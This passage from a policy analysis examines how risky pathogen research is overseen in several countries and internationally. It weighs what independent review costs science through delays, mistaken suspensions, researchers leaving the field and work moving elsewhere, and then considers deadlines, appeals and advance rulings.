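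| Britain | Genetic modification work and listed dangerous microbes | HSE for safety, police for security | Mostly funders and institutions |
| Switzerland | Contained work with pathogens, with permits for the two highest classes | The cantons | Mostly funders and institutions |

All four systems cover private laboratories, but only Denmark's clearly lets a government body review an experiment for the risk of misuse before it starts. Denmark's is also the only one that might cover a dangerous design made on a computer, because its law applies to knowledge as well as microbes.

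### WHO guidance and the missing inspector

A national license applies only in the country that issues it, and no international body licenses this research. WHO's main contribution is a 2022 document, *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. It offers governments, funders, institutions and publishers principles and practical tools for reducing the risks of accidents and misuse. Countries can choose how much of it to adopt. In 2024, WHO added guidance on laboratory biosecurity, and its member states passed a resolution urging one another to strengthen laboratory safety, but none of these documents gives WHO the right to enter a laboratory.

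Existing binding agreements deal with other problems. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its 188 member countries from making or keeping microbes that have no peaceful justification. A virologist who alters a flu virus to prepare for a pandemic has a peaceful justification, so the treaty provides no way to decide whether the experiment is too dangerous. The treaty also has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating a system for checking compliance, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

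UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A committee collects information about those laws. The United Nations entry for Denmark, for instance, lists the sections of its biosecurity order that cover producing, possessing and using controlled materials, and the penalties for breaking them. The committee can't inspect laboratories to check whether they obey these laws.

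The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require governments to tell WHO about outbreaks that might spread internationally. That duty begins when people fall ill, which is too late to prevent an accident.

International checks exist for two viruses, smallpox and polio. WHO teams regularly inspect the two laboratories allowed to keep live smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. For polio, national authorities coordinate with WHO and supervise the laboratories that hold the virus. In Denmark, the national biosecurity center does this.

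Both arrangements depend on governments agreeing on which virus to control and which laboratories may keep it. Governments have no such agreement about enhanced pandemic pathogens, and WHO can't demand a laboratory's records if the country refuses.

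## What outside review costs research

Even a review process that caught every dangerous experiment might do more harm than good if it hindered other research too much. Review can delay projects, stop useful ones by mistake, drive scientists out of the field and push work to places with weaker rules. Scientists have complained about all four, but hardly any of the reviews they complained about were independent. The White House and NIH ran the 2014 pause, NIH's parent department ran P3CO, and NIH chose the projects it suspended in 2025. The complaints are therefore better evidence about slow or clumsy review than about independent review.

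Some critics think outside review targets the wrong danger. Gigi Gronvall told Undark that policymakers were worrying about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". She is probably right that nature is the bigger threat. Even by Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, the riskiest laboratories add less to the yearly chance of a pandemic than nature does. But nobody can stop viruses from evolving in birds the way a reviewer can stop an experiment.

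The American Society for Microbiology opposed the Risky Research Review Act in 2024, asking what the bill would add when agencies were already adopting that year's White House policy. The government has since dropped that policy, which weakens the objection.

### Delay

The coronavirus team that spoke to Undark anonymously hoped its work on natural mutations would help with surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Its university's biosafety committee approved the first experiments.

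In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to continue. A panel of scientists judged the proposal worth funding, but NIH wanted a P3CO review first. The team objected that its deliberately weakened virus could not compete with circulating strains, but NIH overruled it. The team then spent more than a year in exchanges with officials and hundreds of hours on the documents, which it submitted in January 2024. The reviewers asked for more, then rejected the proposal in July, 29 months after the application, partly because the results might no longer be useful.

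The review's slowness had therefore become a reason for refusal. The decision baffled the team's leader, who said the changes already existed in nature and "we're not trying to make the virus transmit better". Those points don't prove the reviewers wrong about the risk, but Michael Imperiale had no doubt the process was too slow. He thought even a three-month wait for a reply was unacceptable.

About 23 of the 29 months passed before the reviewers had the finished documents. Ordinary scientific review took up some of that time, but much of the rest apparently went on working out what P3CO required. Unclear requirements are a more likely cause of the delay than workload, because the P3CO reviewers handled only four projects in more than seven years, though they may have had little time to spare from their other jobs. Independent review can't be the cause, since the reviewers worked for the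 department that funded the research.

Scientists who work with select agents describe similar delays. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that she waited about a month for access to a level 4 laboratory in 1998. After Congress tightened the rules, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the level 3 laboratory where they trained. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Some of the delay came from extra Army rules, and some from background checks and medical tests that most people would want for such work.

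### What the select agent rules did to productivity

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published an attempt to measure how much these rules hindered research. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, leaving out reviews and other papers that the laws would not affect, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes hospital infections but is not a select agent. Morse (2015) reports the results in *Pathogen Security*, and the last column is calculated from them.

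| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella*, not regulated as a select agent | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost per paper also rose for the control, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. After adjusting for the control, the cost rose 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

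Even the adjusted figures may be too high, because funding rose sharply after the anthrax attacks and new laboratories take time to produce papers. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for, and experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are especially expensive. He is not neutral, since he helped design the first select agent rules at the CDC, but the figures support his caution. The same rules applied to both microbes, yet the increase for anthrax was more than twice as large. Ebola laboratories already had tight security, which may account for part of the gap, and changes in the research itself could account for more of it.

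The yearly number of papers rose, so the rules did not stop the research, but they clearly used up some of its money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds. Elizabeth Casman, who led the 2010 study, told Grant that researchers had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. She thought cutting such paperwork would help most.

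An independent agency might reduce this burden. One high-containment institution told Snyder and colleagues that it spent more than $1 million and 1,000 hours of staff time a year on compliance. Several government bodies inspect such laboratories, sometimes repeating one another's checks, and experiments may have to stop for each visit. A single agency could replace several of those inspections, but it would increase the burden if Congress simply added it to the existing bodies.

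### Useful work stopped by mistake

The 2014 pause halted some research it was not meant to cover. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement left many scientists unsure how to proceed. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that one of his grants was on hold for a few months, although he considered the flu strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. He had not proposed making a new virus, and he suspects grant reviewers misunderstood the project.

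The suspensions of 2025 went well beyond virology. NIH (2025) had given institutions 12 days to compare their grants with a six-week-old definition. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis studies among the roughly 40 awards NIH suspended in July. NIH had flagged 12 of them because they might make the bacterium resist treatment or evade tests. Most of the 22 examined how the bacterium becomes drug-resistant, survives treatment or escapes the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it. In a letter to the White House, NIH listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

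NIH staff had prepared a shorter list. According to a Washington Post report cited by Treatment Action Group, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that agency experts had judged safe. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said Memoli's office had asked for every project that might meet the definition and that staff had "inappropriately" removed some. NIH did not deny overruling its experts.

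A brief pause on the full list would have been defensible, especially if Memoli distrusted the staff's judgment. Richard Ebright was accusing some officials at the same institute of hiding dangerous virology. But any project that NIH still considers potential DGOF research has been on hold for about 17 months.

In a letter it published, the American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended research was already under "a high level of review and scrutiny". That wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks the existing reviewers are too lenient. The objection to suspending tuberculosis research is simpler. Drug-resistant strains already infect patients in many countries, so studying resistance in a secure laboratory probably adds little danger, and stopping the research could delay better treatments.

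False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 58 of NIH's roughly 58,000 yearly awards are dangerous. A reviewer who catches all 58 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also stop about 580 harmless projects, ten for every dangerous one. Most of the scientists affected will lose very little if they get an answer within two weeks, but some will have to lay off staff or abandon their experiments if they wait 17 months.

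These mistakes came more from the definition and how officials applied it than from independence. Outside reviewers could still make similar mistakes, especially if they knew little about the microbe. But in 2025, both the experts and the official who overruled them worked inside the agency.

### Scientists who leave or avoid the field

Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agent research rather than comply with the new laws. But Dias and colleagues found that more new scientists had entered research on live select agents, after adjusting for funding. *Klebsiella* research had no similar influx. Many of the new select agent researchers did not stay, although some may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on.

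Fear of punishment may be one reason some researchers left. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a physician and plague researcher, could not account for 30 vials of plague bacteria, and the government prosecuted him. Snyder and colleagues write that many scientists thought the prosecution grossly unfair. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, but many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers. The survey presumably missed most of the people who had already left.

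Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her laboratory in 2015, two years before the police confiscated her weakened viruses. Asked about riskier research since then, she told Undark, "I'm not putting myself out there." Anice Lowen thinks unpredictable enforcement is hardest on students, who may spend two or three years on a project before funders or journals change what they will accept.

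Nobody can count the experiments that scientists decide not to propose. Some of this deterrence is intentional, as when a rule discourages someone from making bird flu spread between mammals. But research suffers when scientists also avoid weakened viruses, as Lakdawala's experience might lead them to do. The July 2026 policy could have this effect because it combines a broad definition with funding bans of up to five years. Gronvall suspects that this was the intention.

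### Research that moves elsewhere

The anonymous coronavirus researcher asked who would do such work if American teams did not, "and what rules are they following?" The question is fair, but no one seems to have counted the projects that moved abroad because of the 2014 pause or P3CO. The disputed coronavirus research in Wuhan is not an example, since NIH awarded the grant for it five months before the pause.

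The select agent study offers only indirect evidence. After the laws took effect, American anthrax researchers collaborated less with foreign colleagues, but Ebola researchers did not. Research on the two microbes also spread to more institutions. Regulation doesn't seem to have driven scientists away, although generous American funding gave them a good reason to stay.

Work can also escape oversight without leaving the country. Snyder and colleagues cite an estimate that private organizations do a quarter of American research on human pathogens, and that about 6% of the total has no federal oversight. When rules cover only some laboratories, work moves to the others, and an independent reviewer with authority over all of them would reduce this.

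Snyder and colleagues also argue that Canada, Switzerland and Britain combine firm regulation with productive science.

| Country | Biomedical and health papers per million people | Papers per $1 million of government life sciences funding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 874 | 7.2 |
| Canada | 1,263 | 45.8 |
| Switzerland | 2,623 | 63.8 |
| Britain | 1,234 | 24.4 |

These figures are weak evidence about dangerous pathogen research because they cover all of biomedicine and health science. If the riskiest work produces 0.1% of papers, Canada could lose all of it and publish about 49 fewer papers out of nearly 49,000. The funding comparison is even less reliable because it compares NIH's whole budget with that of a single Swiss funder and omits other public funding for Swiss research. This helps explain why Swiss scientists appear to be nine times as productive per dollar as Americans.

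The totals also don't show how much these countries would have published under looser rules. A better test would compare Canadian pathogen research before and after licensing began in December 2015, with an unregulated field as a control. Even that test would mainly measure the effect of licensing laboratories, because Canada leaves most decisions about individual experiments to institutions. Still, the comparison between countries makes it hard to argue that national regulation cripples biomedical research as a whole.

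### Deadlines, appeals and advance rulings

A deadline for the final review, such as the U.S. government's current 90-day target, would have cut that stage from about six months to three, but the coronavirus team's whole wait only from 29 months to 26. Separate deadlines for deciding whether a project needs review and for telling the applicant which documents to supply could have saved much more time.

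What happens when reviewers miss a deadline also matters. If the project goes ahead automatically, an overworked panel may let through something dangerous. Automatic refusal would in effect ban research whenever the panel is short of staff. A safer rule would keep the worrying experiment on hold, let the rest of the grant continue, and require the panel to publish how many deadlines it misses.

Deadlines without enough staff would encourage superficial reviews. Marc Lipsitch supported much of the 2025 executive order but worried about how the administration would carry it out while cutting health agencies, according to Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*.

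An appeal would be more useful when reviewers have misunderstood a project, as Pekosz suspects they did with his. The appeals board that Snyder and colleagues propose would screen out cases without merit, and a successful appeal could prompt the regulator to reconsider the rule. But researchers will appeal refusals and nobody has much reason to appeal an approval, so over time the board would hear mostly about excessive caution and might push reviewers toward leniency. Letting a reviewer who voted against a project appeal its approval would partly correct this.

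Advance rulings could prevent more of these problems. A scientist would describe an experiment before applying for money, and the regulator would decide whether it needed special review. Tax authorities give similar rulings to people planning unusual transactions. Snyder and colleagues want prompt decisions, legal protection for anyone who follows the regulator's advice, and publication of answers that would help others. One ruling on common tuberculosis techniques might have resolved questions about several of the 12 grants that NIH flagged over drug resistance. The coronavirus team could have learned in 2022 whether reviewers would compare its virus with the weakened laboratory version or the original strain.

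A ruling would depend on what the scientist disclosed and what everyone expected to happen, so it would have to lapse if the experiment had an unexpected result. The regulator would also have to keep the most sensitive rulings confidential.

Staff would also have to answer scientists who ask whether their work needs review. The 25 staff that S. 854 would give its board would already be busy with funding notices, so unless Congress provided more, scientists might wait months for an answer.
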